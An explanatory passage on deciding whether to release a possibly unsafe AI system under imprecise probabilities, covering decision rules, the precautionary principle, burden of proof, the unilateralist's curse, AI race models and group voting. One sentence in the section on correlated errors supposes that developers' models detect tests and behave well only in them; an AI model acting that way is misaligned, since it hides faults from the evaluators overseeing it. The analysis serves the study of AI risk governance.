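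Excluding extreme opinions may not solve the problem. Vallinder proves this for a coin of unknown bias in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. Suppose every committee member must initially put the probability of heads between 10% and 90%, and nobody may rule out any possible bias. The coin then lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Some member will still put the probability of heads at 80%. This could be someone who started at 89%, as firmly as if they had already seen 3,100 heads in 3,500 tosses. The same is true of every other value between 10% and 90%, because although each member moves towards 50%, there is no limit to how stubborn a member can be.

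Some philosophers accept this result. Joyce, whose version of the theory Vallinder criticises, thinks that someone who knows nothing about a coin also has no definite view about how tosses should change their mind. Others want to restrict the starting range. Rinard argues that a completely open range is never a legitimate state of belief, and Walley argues that ranges almost as wide can still lead to reasonable conclusions. Limiting how firmly members may hold their starting opinions would solve the problem for the coin. If nobody may hold one more firmly than ten tosses would justify, then 500 heads in 1,000 tosses will leave every member's estimate of the chance of heads between 49.5% and 50.5%.

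Another reply is to drop members who predicted the evidence badly, or to give more weight to those who predicted it well. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) develops a version of weighting. Vallinder considers weights promising but says that dropping members can make the conclusion depend on the order in which evidence arrives, and might leave nobody on the committee. Vallinder also argues that people who adopted ranges to avoid going beyond their evidence must go beyond it somewhere, because otherwise they would learn almost nothing.

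None of these replies helps the developer much, because its range fails to narrow for a different reason: its tests cannot distinguish an undetectable fault from safety, however open-minded the committee is. Weighting members by how well they predicted the results would even favour the pessimists slightly, because a member who put the chance of an undetectable fault at 10% gave an endless run of clean results a 90% chance, while one who put it at zero gave such a run only 80%.

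The developer needs a different kind of evidence. If a new inspection method exposed at least 60% of the faults that tests miss, a clean inspection would lower the top of the range from 11.1% to the action threshold of 4.8%, or below it.

### Decision rules for the range

Without such a method, the threshold falls inside the range. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same difficulty with precautions for AI systems that might be sentient, where we can't confidently apply a probability threshold if we don't know which side of it a system is on. The developer therefore needs another rule for choosing.

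Let holding back have a value of 0, proceeding with a safe system a value of 1, and proceeding with an unsafe one a value of −20. If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, the expected value of proceeding is 1 − 21p. After unlimited clean tests, this gives:

| Probability of an undetectable fault at the start | Probability of being unsafe now | Expected value of proceeding |
|---|---|---|
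| 0% | 0% | +1.00 |
| 3% | 3.6% | +0.24 |
| 5% | 5.9% | −0.24 |
| 10% | 11.1% | −1.33 |

A developer that uses *worst-case expected value* chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. The lowest expected value is −1.33 for proceeding and 0 for holding back, so the developer holds back. It would proceed only if the whole range were below the action threshold.

*Minimax regret* also counts missed benefits. The regret of an option is how far it falls short of the best option, and the developer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Proceeding has its largest regret, 1.33, at the top of the range, and holding back has its largest, 1, at the bottom, so the developer again holds back, though by a small margin. If it could justify lowering the upper limit for undetectable faults from 10% to 8%, the largest regret from proceeding would fall to 0.91 and the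 developer would proceed. Under the worst-case rule it would still hold back.

A developer could also pick a *best guess* within the range and use the ordinary threshold. It would proceed if its guess were 3% and hold back if it were 5%. This makes the decision simple but hides how arbitrary it is. Treating all possibilities as equally likely is also arbitrary, because the answer depends on how the developer lists them. If it splits its 20% equally between detectable and undetectable faults, the undetectable share is 10%. If it splits the 20% equally among ten kinds of fault, only one of them undetectable, the share is 2%.

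Finally, the developer could look for an option that does *tolerably* across the whole range, for instance one whose regret never exceeds 1.2. Under that limit, holding back is acceptable but proceeding is not. Both would be acceptable with a limit of 1.5, and neither would be with a limit of 0.9.

| Rule | Undetectable faults 0–10% | Undetectable faults 0–8% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected value | Hold back | Hold back |
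| Minimax regret | Hold back | Proceed |
| Best guess of 3% | Proceed | Proceed |
| Regret never above 1.2 | Hold back | Either |

Looking for a tolerable option is most useful when it leads the developer to consider more than two choices. Suppose a limited trial would provide 30% of the benefit of a full release if the system is safe and do 10% of the harm if it is unsafe. Across the range of probabilities, the trial's expected value would be between +0.04 and +0.30, which is always better than holding back. Its regret would be at most 0.7. But a trial helps only if the developer can contain the harm, which may be impossible with a very dangerous system.

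### When the worst case should decide

An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology for which governments should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, rather than wait until they can quantify costs and benefits. This rule, usually called maximin, requires no probabilities. Worst-case expected value is a milder version that uses whatever range of probabilities the evidence supports.

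As a general rule, maximin is too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option pays 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another pays 15 or 5. Under maximin we would take the first, and give up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only if four conditions hold:

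- We have no reliable probabilities.
- We care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options we reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

A company deciding whether to release a slightly better chatbot might meet the second condition. That condition is harder to meet if the system could save millions of lives, and people who agree about the dangers may then disagree about whether to use the rule. Daniel Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions make the choice fairly easy. If caution guarantees safety and sacrifices almost nothing, most other decision rules will also favour it.

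Worst-case reasoning can also go wrong when people make related decisions one at a time. In an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, someone offers you two bets on a coin about which you know nothing. One loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. If you judged each bet separately by its worst case, you would refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5. A developer or regulator should therefore judge related releases and safeguards together where it can.

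### The precautionary principle

Governments facing this kind of doubt often appeal to the precautionary principle, which grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) cites a count of at least fourteen international documents that contain some version of it.

In its weak form, the precautionary principle means that lack of certainty does not justify delaying protective measures. The 1992 Rio Declaration applies this to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government that accepts the weak form cannot refuse to regulate AI merely because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which considers the principle's place in international law, objects that opponents of AI regulation rely on scientific uncertainty in this way. Sunstein regards the weak form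 as a truism but a useful one, since nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey wanted no costly action on global warming until we were sure it was a problem. The weak form does not specify which measures to take.

In its strong form, as Sunstein defines it, the principle calls for regulating anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence or expensive the regulation. An intermediate version, which Sunstein takes from the legal scholar Richard Stewart, requires anyone who wants to do something potentially harmful to use the best available safety technology unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk. A stricter one prohibits the activity until they have shown this.

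The main objection to the strong form is that it can forbid every option. Releasing a powerful AI system might cause a catastrophe. Holding it back might leave us without a defence against a pandemic, or let a hostile government get ahead. If the possibility of disaster rules out an action, neither choice is allowed. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, they tend to mind a loss more than a missed benefit of the same size, so they notice the harm done by new technology more than the harm done by going without it.

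Steel points out that requiring a minimum amount of evidence does not solve this, because the dangers on both sides may meet the requirement. Another reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Alan Randall, is that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This is a good answer in cases like asbestos, where governments waited too long for proof. It is less helpful for advanced AI, because people disagree about how the dangers compare.

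Steel's own solution is *proportionality*, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle we use to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. Efficiency means that we should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

For example, suppose experiments show that a new model can help novices make a dangerous virus, and nobody has comparable evidence that a six-month delay would cause mass deaths. The rule "avoid anything that might cause mass deaths" fails Steel's consistency test, because a delay might cause them too. The rule "avoid anything that experiments suggest could cause mass deaths" passes, and it supports a delay. If the developer could prevent the harm equally well by removing the model's knowledge of virology, and this had fewer drawbacks than a delay, efficiency would favour that instead.

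So Steel can answer the charge that the principle is always incoherent. But if the evidence that proceeding could be catastrophic is no better than the evidence that holding back could be, the principle counts against both and can't justify either. The developer then has to go back to comparing losses.

Whether a harm is irreversible may break the tie. Sunstein's later article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), defends special precautions when a harm may be irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is. Regulators should then be willing to pay to keep the ability to prevent the harm later, which is the option value discussed earlier. Because a government can end a pause in AI development but nobody can undo human extinction, this argument supports holding back if the pause itself is reversible. Sunstein warns, though, that irreversible harms could follow from any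 choice, including regulation. If a pause allowed a dictatorship to gain permanent control, that would be as hard to undo as many of the disasters the pause was meant to prevent.

### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer may proceed if critics have to show that its system is unsafe, but must wait if it has to show that the system is safe enough. The Wingspread Statement, issued by scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in 1998, puts the burden on whoever proposes an activity. In an article for the Gulf Times, Maciej Kuziemski argues that governments could use the precautionary principle to shift responsibility to the creators of algorithms.

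The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that proposals like these usually require proof of safety up to some threshold, not absolute proof. In the running example, suppose a regulator sets this at the action threshold of 4.8%. After unlimited clean tests, the probability that the system is unsafe is between 0 and 11.1%. If the developer has to show that it is no higher than 4.8%, the developer fails and must hold back. If a critic has to show that it is higher, the critic fails and the developer may proceed. The outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, even though the evidence and the loss ratio are the same. It also depends on the threshold, because a developer who bore the burden could still proceed if it only had to show that the probability was below 12%.

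The burden of proof also affects what people try to find out. A developer that must show its system is safe has a reason to pay for research on faults that current tests miss. If critics must show that it is unsafe, the developer may be better off not looking, and critics usually have less access to the system. Critics can also have good grounds for concern without being able to prove that disaster will follow, as was true of the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. But a regulator that never has to justify delays has little reason to find out how much harm they cause. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden, so that those who want regulation must provide some evidence of serious harm and those who want to proceed must provide information about the activity.

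A statistical method sometimes assigns the burden of proof without anyone noticing. Researchers usually assume there is no effect unless the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption. This protects science from false discoveries. But a developer who tests for harm this way treats the system as harmless until the data show otherwise, and a small test will often miss a real harm. Several philosophers therefore want regulators to worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm.

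Toxicologists use a more cautious default. When they know what dose of a chemical is acceptable in animals, they typically divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. They don't have to believe that people are 100 times as sensitive to do this. The limit protects people and can be revised when better information is available.

In the running example, better information never arrives, so requiring the developer to prove the system safe enough before release amounts to a permanent ban, while allowing release until a critic proves otherwise gives permanent permission. A legislature choosing between these rules is in effect deciding whether to release the system, and it should compare the losses as carefully as it would in a vote on the release. It could also require a review of the default whenever researchers develop a method that can detect faults the old tests missed.

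## When any one party can go ahead alone

The earlier sections assumed that one developer made the decision, or that a regulator made it for everyone. In practice several companies and governments can build similar systems, and if one of them proceeds, the others can't prevent the consequences by holding back. The outcome therefore depends on the party most willing to go ahead. That party may have the lowest loss ratio, like the developer with a ratio of 10 who was satisfied after only six clean series. But even parties with identical values will proceed too often, because they make different mistakes.

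### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N parties who all want to take a step only if it is good for everyone. Each party's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent. Let p be the chance that one party mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one. All N parties then judge it correctly with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong and acts is

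**P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of the step is −1. A party will think the step is beneficial if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time.

| Parties able to act | Chance that at least one takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

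The *unilateralist's curse* is the tendency for an action to be taken too often when any one of several well-meaning parties can take it alone. It can occur even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased. In a large group, the average estimate of the action's value will usually be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines whether the action is taken, and it tends to rise further above the truth as the group grows. Auctions have a similar problem called the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

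The parties would rarely miss a beneficial step. If its true value were +1, all five would have to misjudge it for nobody to take it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

The curse also arises in the running example. With a loss ratio of 20 and an endless run of clean tests, a developer should proceed only if it initially put the chance of an undetectable fault at 4% or less. Suppose five developers could each publish the weights of such a system. If they pooled everything they know, they would put the chance at 5%, but each developer's own estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Any given developer has a 16% chance of arriving at 4% or less, and there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five will make this mistake, which testing could not reveal.

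Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The curse is milder when others can reverse the step, although they may waste effort undoing it or get into a repeated struggle with the party that took it.

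### Three remedies

A party can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if nobody else would act, so it should decide as if its own estimate were the most favourable of all the parties' estimates. Experienced bidders do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate of a step's value each party should require before acting, assuming that the true values of possible steps vary around zero as widely as the errors in the estimates do. If only one party can act, it should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. If two parties can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, about 1.

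The two-party case shows where these numbers come from. A party with an estimate of 0.54 should expect a true value of only 0.27, because half of the variation in estimates is error. If it then assumes that the other party's estimate was lower than its own, the expected value falls by another 0.27, to zero, so the party has no reason to prefer acting over not acting. If the other party makes no correction and acts on any estimate above zero, its failure to act means its estimate was zero or below. That is stronger evidence against acting, and it raises the first party's threshold to about 0.84.

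With four parties, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance that someone takes a step with a true value of −1 from 50% to 9%. It also lowers the chance that someone takes a step with a true value of +1, from almost 100% to 94%.

The parties can also share their evidence before deciding, or agree to follow a group rule even if they still disagree. The table compares these approaches for five parties with independent errors.

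| Approach | Harmful step taken (true value −1) | Beneficial step taken (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Each requires an estimate of at least 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| One party decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All pool their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Pooling information works best in theory, but rival companies may not want to reveal what they know, and some evidence is dangerous to share. A laboratory that has found a way to make its model design a virus can't safely circulate the details. People also often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

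A group rule is less demanding, since people only have to change what they do. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar in California produced safety guidelines the following year. When no vote is possible, a party can consider whether a majority of those able to act would be in favour, and act only if it thinks so.

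Deciding who should have a vote is harder. People who thought a technology too dangerous to build may never have acquired the ability to build it, so a vote among those who can build it will tend to favour going ahead. A vote among AI developers would have this problem and would also leave out nearly everyone who bears the risk. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether to extend the vote to everyone affected and whether to include a party that intends to ignore the result, but they leave both questions open.

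### Objections to the curse

The formula assumes independent errors, but AI developers' errors are probably correlated because developers read the same research and use similar tests. If half of the variation in each estimate comes from an error that all five parties share, the chance that at least one takes the harmful step falls from 58% to about 41%.

But shared errors also make the remedies less effective. With the same amount of shared error, a group that pools all five estimates takes the harmful step about 10% of the time, compared with 1% when the errors are independent. If every developer's model detects the same tests and behaves well in them, the developers could all agree and still be wrong.

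Another objection is that people who acted alone have often done much good. The LessWrong essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists Ignaz Semmelweis, Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their advice. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that their advice seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing.

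They offer several explanations. We may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. Past societies may have been so hostile to independent thinking that the curse partly made up for it. Or humanity may have been lucky, since the benefits of science could amount to one large bet that paid off. If it was luck, people should still correct for the curse, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, and that deference persists, correcting for the curse alone could make things worse.

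The essay's examples are also a poor guide to releasing a dangerous AI system, because neither Semmelweis nor Petrov imposed an irreversible new risk on the whole world. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, and they could have stopped if it had not helped. Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided alone to hold back when he declined to report an apparent American missile attack in 1983.

The essay is more persuasive about the dangers of conformity. People already defer to their group out of loyalty and fear of punishment, and a rule against acting alone could protect a majority that is wrong. For example, an employee who reveals that her company is hiding a safety problem is acting alone, and her colleagues might well vote to stop her. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably would not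 have. They suggest also counting the views of outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers published. One reader of the essay proposed "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," because dissent makes a group's judgement worth having.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch those side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. A developer can therefore worry less about the curse if somebody else will check its decision and can still reverse it, but nobody can reverse the decision to publish a model's weights once they are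 out.

### A race with a shared catastrophe

Real developers and governments also compete, and a party that goes first may gain a great deal at the others' expense. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models a race between two parties to launch artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The first to launch ends the race and takes most or all of the prize, but if the launch goes wrong, both parties suffer the same catastrophe. More time spent on safety research makes a launch safer. Each party cares only about its own expected gains.

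Let r be the risk that a launch ends in catastrophe, G the value of the prize, C the cost of launching and D each party's loss from a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the two parties can expect:

- **Launching first:** (1 − r) × G − r × D − C
- **Letting the rival launch:** −r × D

The loss from a catastrophe, r × D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a party compares them. Launching first is better whenever

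**(1 − r) × G > C**

The severity of the catastrophe does not affect this condition. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not attack can hope to avoid war altogether, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back.

Tan's single planner weighs both parties' gains and losses together and can decide that nobody launches. The table gives the highest risk at which each decision-maker would launch, for a prize of 100 and a launch cost of 9. The figures are illustrative.

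| Each party's loss from a catastrophe | Planner | One party with no rival | Party in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 91% |
| 1,800 | 2.5% | 4.8% | 91% |
| 9,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 91% |

Tan calls the gap between the last two columns the "suicide region". In this region, a party launches even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody launched. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because a party with no rival becomes more cautious while a party in the race does not. Even the party with no rival accepts about twice the risk the planner would, because it ignores the other party's losses.

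The cancellation assumes that if one party doesn't launch, its rival will, at the same level of risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and each party would lose 900 in a catastrophe. A party that launches first can expect to lose 109, and one that lets its rival launch can expect to lose 180. If neither launches, both lose nothing. So a party that expects its rival to launch should launch first, but a party that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. Racing to launch and holding back are both stable outcomes, but racing leaves both parties worse off.

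Tan acknowledges that a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes rivals who have not yet started racing, whereas his own takes the opponent's acceleration as given. His result is therefore weaker evidence that rivals could never build trust than it is about what happens once trust is gone. His condition for going first also compares launching and following at the same moment. If letting the rival go first meant a later and safer launch, the two catastrophe terms would differ and no longer cancel.

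Two other papers reach more hopeful conclusions. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state pauses if it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough, and a frontrunner that is likely to win may pause even while its rival races. The danger is greatest when the two are nearly level, because each then has the most to fear from the other going first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that if winning the race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating and the chance of doom is at least 10%, a state would need odds of about 3 to 1 on winning before breaking an agreement made sense. But if winning were worth ten times as much as cooperating and losing were worth nothing, about an 11% chance of winning would be enough.

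The disagreement is therefore largely about how much winning is worth. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, and proposes giving it a larger share. In the example, with a 10% risk and a catastrophe costing 900, the loser would need about 48% of the prize before the parties waited as long as the planner would. A penalty that falls only on the party that launches would also help, because it would not cancel out when a party compares launching with letting the other launch. To match the planner's caution, the penalty would have to be twice each party's loss from the catastrophe, which Tan concedes nobody could pay. A penalty as large as the prize would still lower the racing party's limit from 91% to about 46%.

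### Fear of a careless rival

Even a party that is very worried about AI has an extra reason to launch first if it thinks its rival is more careless, because holding back would expose it to the rival's more dangerous launch. Tan calls this reason the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in risk between the two launches.

Suppose a party puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 21%. If a catastrophe would cost nothing, the party should go first only for a prize of at least 11, enough to cover the launch cost of 9 after allowing for failure. If a catastrophe would cost 900, the saviour premium is also 9, so the difference of one percentage point is enough to justify launching even if the prize is worthless. A frightening accident could then speed up the race, because it would make each party more afraid of what the other might launch.

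The premium depends on beliefs that are hard to check. Each party can think it is the safer one, and if they all do, at least one must be wrong. The party that most overestimates its own safety then has the strongest reason to go first, which is another form of the unilateralist's curse.

The argument also works only if launching first stops the rival. If the rival launches anyway and the two risks are independent, a party with a 20% risk raises the chance of catastrophe from the rival's 30% to 44%. A company that says it must build dangerous systems because others will build them less carefully should therefore explain how its launch prevents theirs. Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development, described in a later section, are one attempt to avoid the choice between launching first and leaving it to a less careful rival.

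### Experiments with an uncertain danger point

If fear of a catastrophe can keep rivals cooperating, it matters whether they know where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

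When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the target but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss. Sixteen bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four had at most a 20% chance of escaping it.

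Groups that didn't know the exact target proposed higher targets than the others but bought about half as many chips. They bought an average of 77 when only the target was uncertain, compared with 151 when everything was known. Most students in these groups also bought fewer chips than they had pledged, while 98% of students who knew the target bought at least as many as they had pledged.

The students' incentives explain the difference. If a group is about to reach a known target of 150, a student who holds back one €1 chip saves less than €1 and makes each student, including himself, lose €15. If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of that loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20 of the €1 he spent. The ten students together get back €2, so the group would want the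 chip even though no selfish member would buy it.

The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the target lies in a range w chips wide, a chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which covers the €1 cost only if w is at most 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges.

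| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None | 18% |

In the second row, the six other groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the last three rows, only one group had any chance, and it was 7%. Shrinking the range from 100 chips to 20 therefore did not help groups avoid the loss, but shrinking it from 20 to 10 helped a lot.

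Later experiments with repeated rounds found a smaller effect. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six contributed money over ten rounds. When the players knew they needed $120, 90% of groups reached it. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% of groups contributed $120. A warning halfway through that narrowed the range to $108–132 raised that share to 70%, but with ten groups in each condition the improvement was not statistically significant. A vaguer warning, of $84–156, made little difference.

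Groups can also fail when they know the target. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell studied 750 people and compared a target that required half of the players' money with one that required three quarters. All groups reached the easier target when they knew it, and 80% contributed that much when it was uncertain. For the harder target, 64% of groups contributed enough when they knew it and 28% when it was uncertain.

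### From climate games to AI

Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell their students that the experiment was about climate change, so the results could apply to other shared dangers. AI developers face a similar problem, since nobody knows how capable a system can become before its developers lose control of it. The experiments suggest that rivals could cooperate while disagreeing about how bad a catastrophe would be, as long as they agreed on where the danger begins. They also suggest that research could considerably narrow the uncertainty about where the danger begins without making rivals more cooperative, even if it helped each developer judge its own systems.

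The AI problem is harder than these games in several ways. When one player bought too few chips, another could make up the shortfall by buying more, but a careful developer cannot cancel out a rival's catastrophic launch. The players also knew the exact range and that every value in it was equally likely, whereas AI developers dispute the range itself. Finally, no player won a prize for pushing the group past the danger point, whereas a developer may be rewarded for going ahead.

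Other differences may make cooperation on AI easier. A few large developers might be able to watch one another more easily than ten anonymous students who chose only once, and governments can punish those who break an agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Negotiators could similarly set a definite limit on AI development and penalize crossing it, so that cooperation would not depend on knowing where the real danger lies. The games do not test whether such a limit would hold, so their success rates can't be used as forecasts for AI. But cooperation failed in the games because each player's own restraint made little difference to the risk, and the same could well be true for AI.

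*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used a game explicitly about AI, in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after a win or tie, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

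The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so the findings need to be replicated.

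The experiment supports the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, and perhaps that caution can too. In a simulation the researchers built to interpret the results, the most successful strategy at the highest risk was to start safely and then respond to what the opponent did. At the lowest risk, it was to choose unsafe development every time. But each player risked only their own setback, so the experiment did not test Tan's claim that people will ignore a catastrophe they would share. Every pair also competed under the same rules, so the experiment could not measure how much more safely people would have acted without a race.

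## When several parties must be convinced together

A *unanimity rule*, under which the parties take a step only if all of them agree, replaces the unilateralist's curse with the opposite problem, that a single party can block a beneficial step. In the previous section's model, when any of five parties can act alone, someone takes a harmful step 58% of the time. If all five have to agree, they take a harmful step only about once in 10,000 cases, but they also take a beneficial step only 42% of the time.

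Those parties all want the same thing and differ only in the mistakes they make, but parties with different loss ratios can disagree even when none of them is mistaken.

### The strictest party's threshold

Suppose three parties must decide about the system in the running example. They share every test result and agree on every probability, but their loss ratios are 10, 20 and 100. By the earlier calculation, the first two are willing to proceed after 13 clean series, but the third never is. The group would therefore proceed after 13 clean series if it decides by majority, but never if it needs unanimity, because the strictest party's threshold then governs.

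The outcome reverses if the system is already in use and all three must agree to withdraw it. After six clean series, the party with a loss ratio of 10 wants to keep the system, so it stays in use even though the other two would withdraw it. Lasting doubt blocks whichever step requires consent. A negotiated joint pause in AI development requires each government's consent, so the least worried government can prevent it. If a law requires several agencies to approve each new model, the most worried agency can block approval.

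Legislators can change which step needs consent by giving approvals an expiry date. If an approval lapses after a year unless all three parties renew it, the strictest party regains its veto every year.

A group that can't agree on any of its options can also look for different ones. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study AI deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder finds them acceptable. In one of their examples, each of three configurations is unacceptable to at least one of three stakeholders, but all three stakeholders accept a mix that uses the configurations 25%, 60% and 15% of the time. If no mix is acceptable to everyone, Choo and colleagues recommend changing the options, for instance by adding safeguards, rather than searching longer for a compromise.

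This could work in the running example. Suppose a limited trial would do 5% of the harm of a full release if the system is unsafe and provide 25% of the benefit if it is safe. For the strictest party, the trial has a loss ratio of 100 × 5/25, or 20, so that party would agree to the trial after 13 clean series. Mixing is less helpful when a single failure could be catastrophic, because a company that sends only a tenth of its traffic to a dangerous model may delay the catastrophe without preventing it.

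### Voting on private warnings

A unanimity rule may not prevent false clearances, although people usually expect it to. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that requiring a unanimous jury can fail to protect innocent defendants when jurors hold private information and vote strategically.

Their reasoning also applies to a panel of five reviewers who must all approve a release. Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, each reviewer privately runs a check that is right 80% of the time, and all five have a loss ratio of 20. They vote without talking to each other.

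A reviewer whose check produced a warning changes the outcome only if the other four reviewers all vote to proceed, because otherwise the panel holds back anyway. If they vote according to their checks, her vote matters only when all four of their checks were clean. Her warning multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 4, and each clean check divides them by 4, which leaves odds of 1 to 64, or a probability of about 1.5%. This is below her action threshold of 4.8%, so she should vote to proceed despite the warning.

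The other reviewers can reason the same way. But if they all ignored their warnings, their votes would contain no information, and she would have no reason to trust them over her own check. In the stable outcome, reviewers ignore their warnings only some of the time. A reviewer with a warning votes to proceed about 9% of the time in a panel of five and about 68% of the time in a panel of 20, where each reviewer relies on more colleagues.

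| Panel and rule | How reviewers vote | Unsafe system cleared | Safe system held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reviewers, all must agree | By their own checks | 0.03% | 67% |
| 5 reviewers, all must agree | Strategically | 0.15% | 63% |
| 20 reviewers, all must agree | By their own checks | Almost never | 99% |
| 20 reviewers, all must agree | Strategically | 0.26% | 74% |
| 20 reviewers, 12 must agree | By their own checks | 0.01% | 1% |

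When reviewers vote strategically, the larger panel clears more unsafe systems than the smaller one. Requiring only 12 approvals out of 20 makes both errors rarer and gives reviewers no reason to vote against the results of their own checks. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove similar results for juries.

The argument depends on reviewers not sharing their warnings with each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds mistrials and discussion before the vote to the model, and finds that jurors can then vote sincerely and that unanimity performs well. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six people. Under a unanimity rule, many did vote to convict when their own information pointed to innocence, but wrongful convictions were still rarer than under majority rule.

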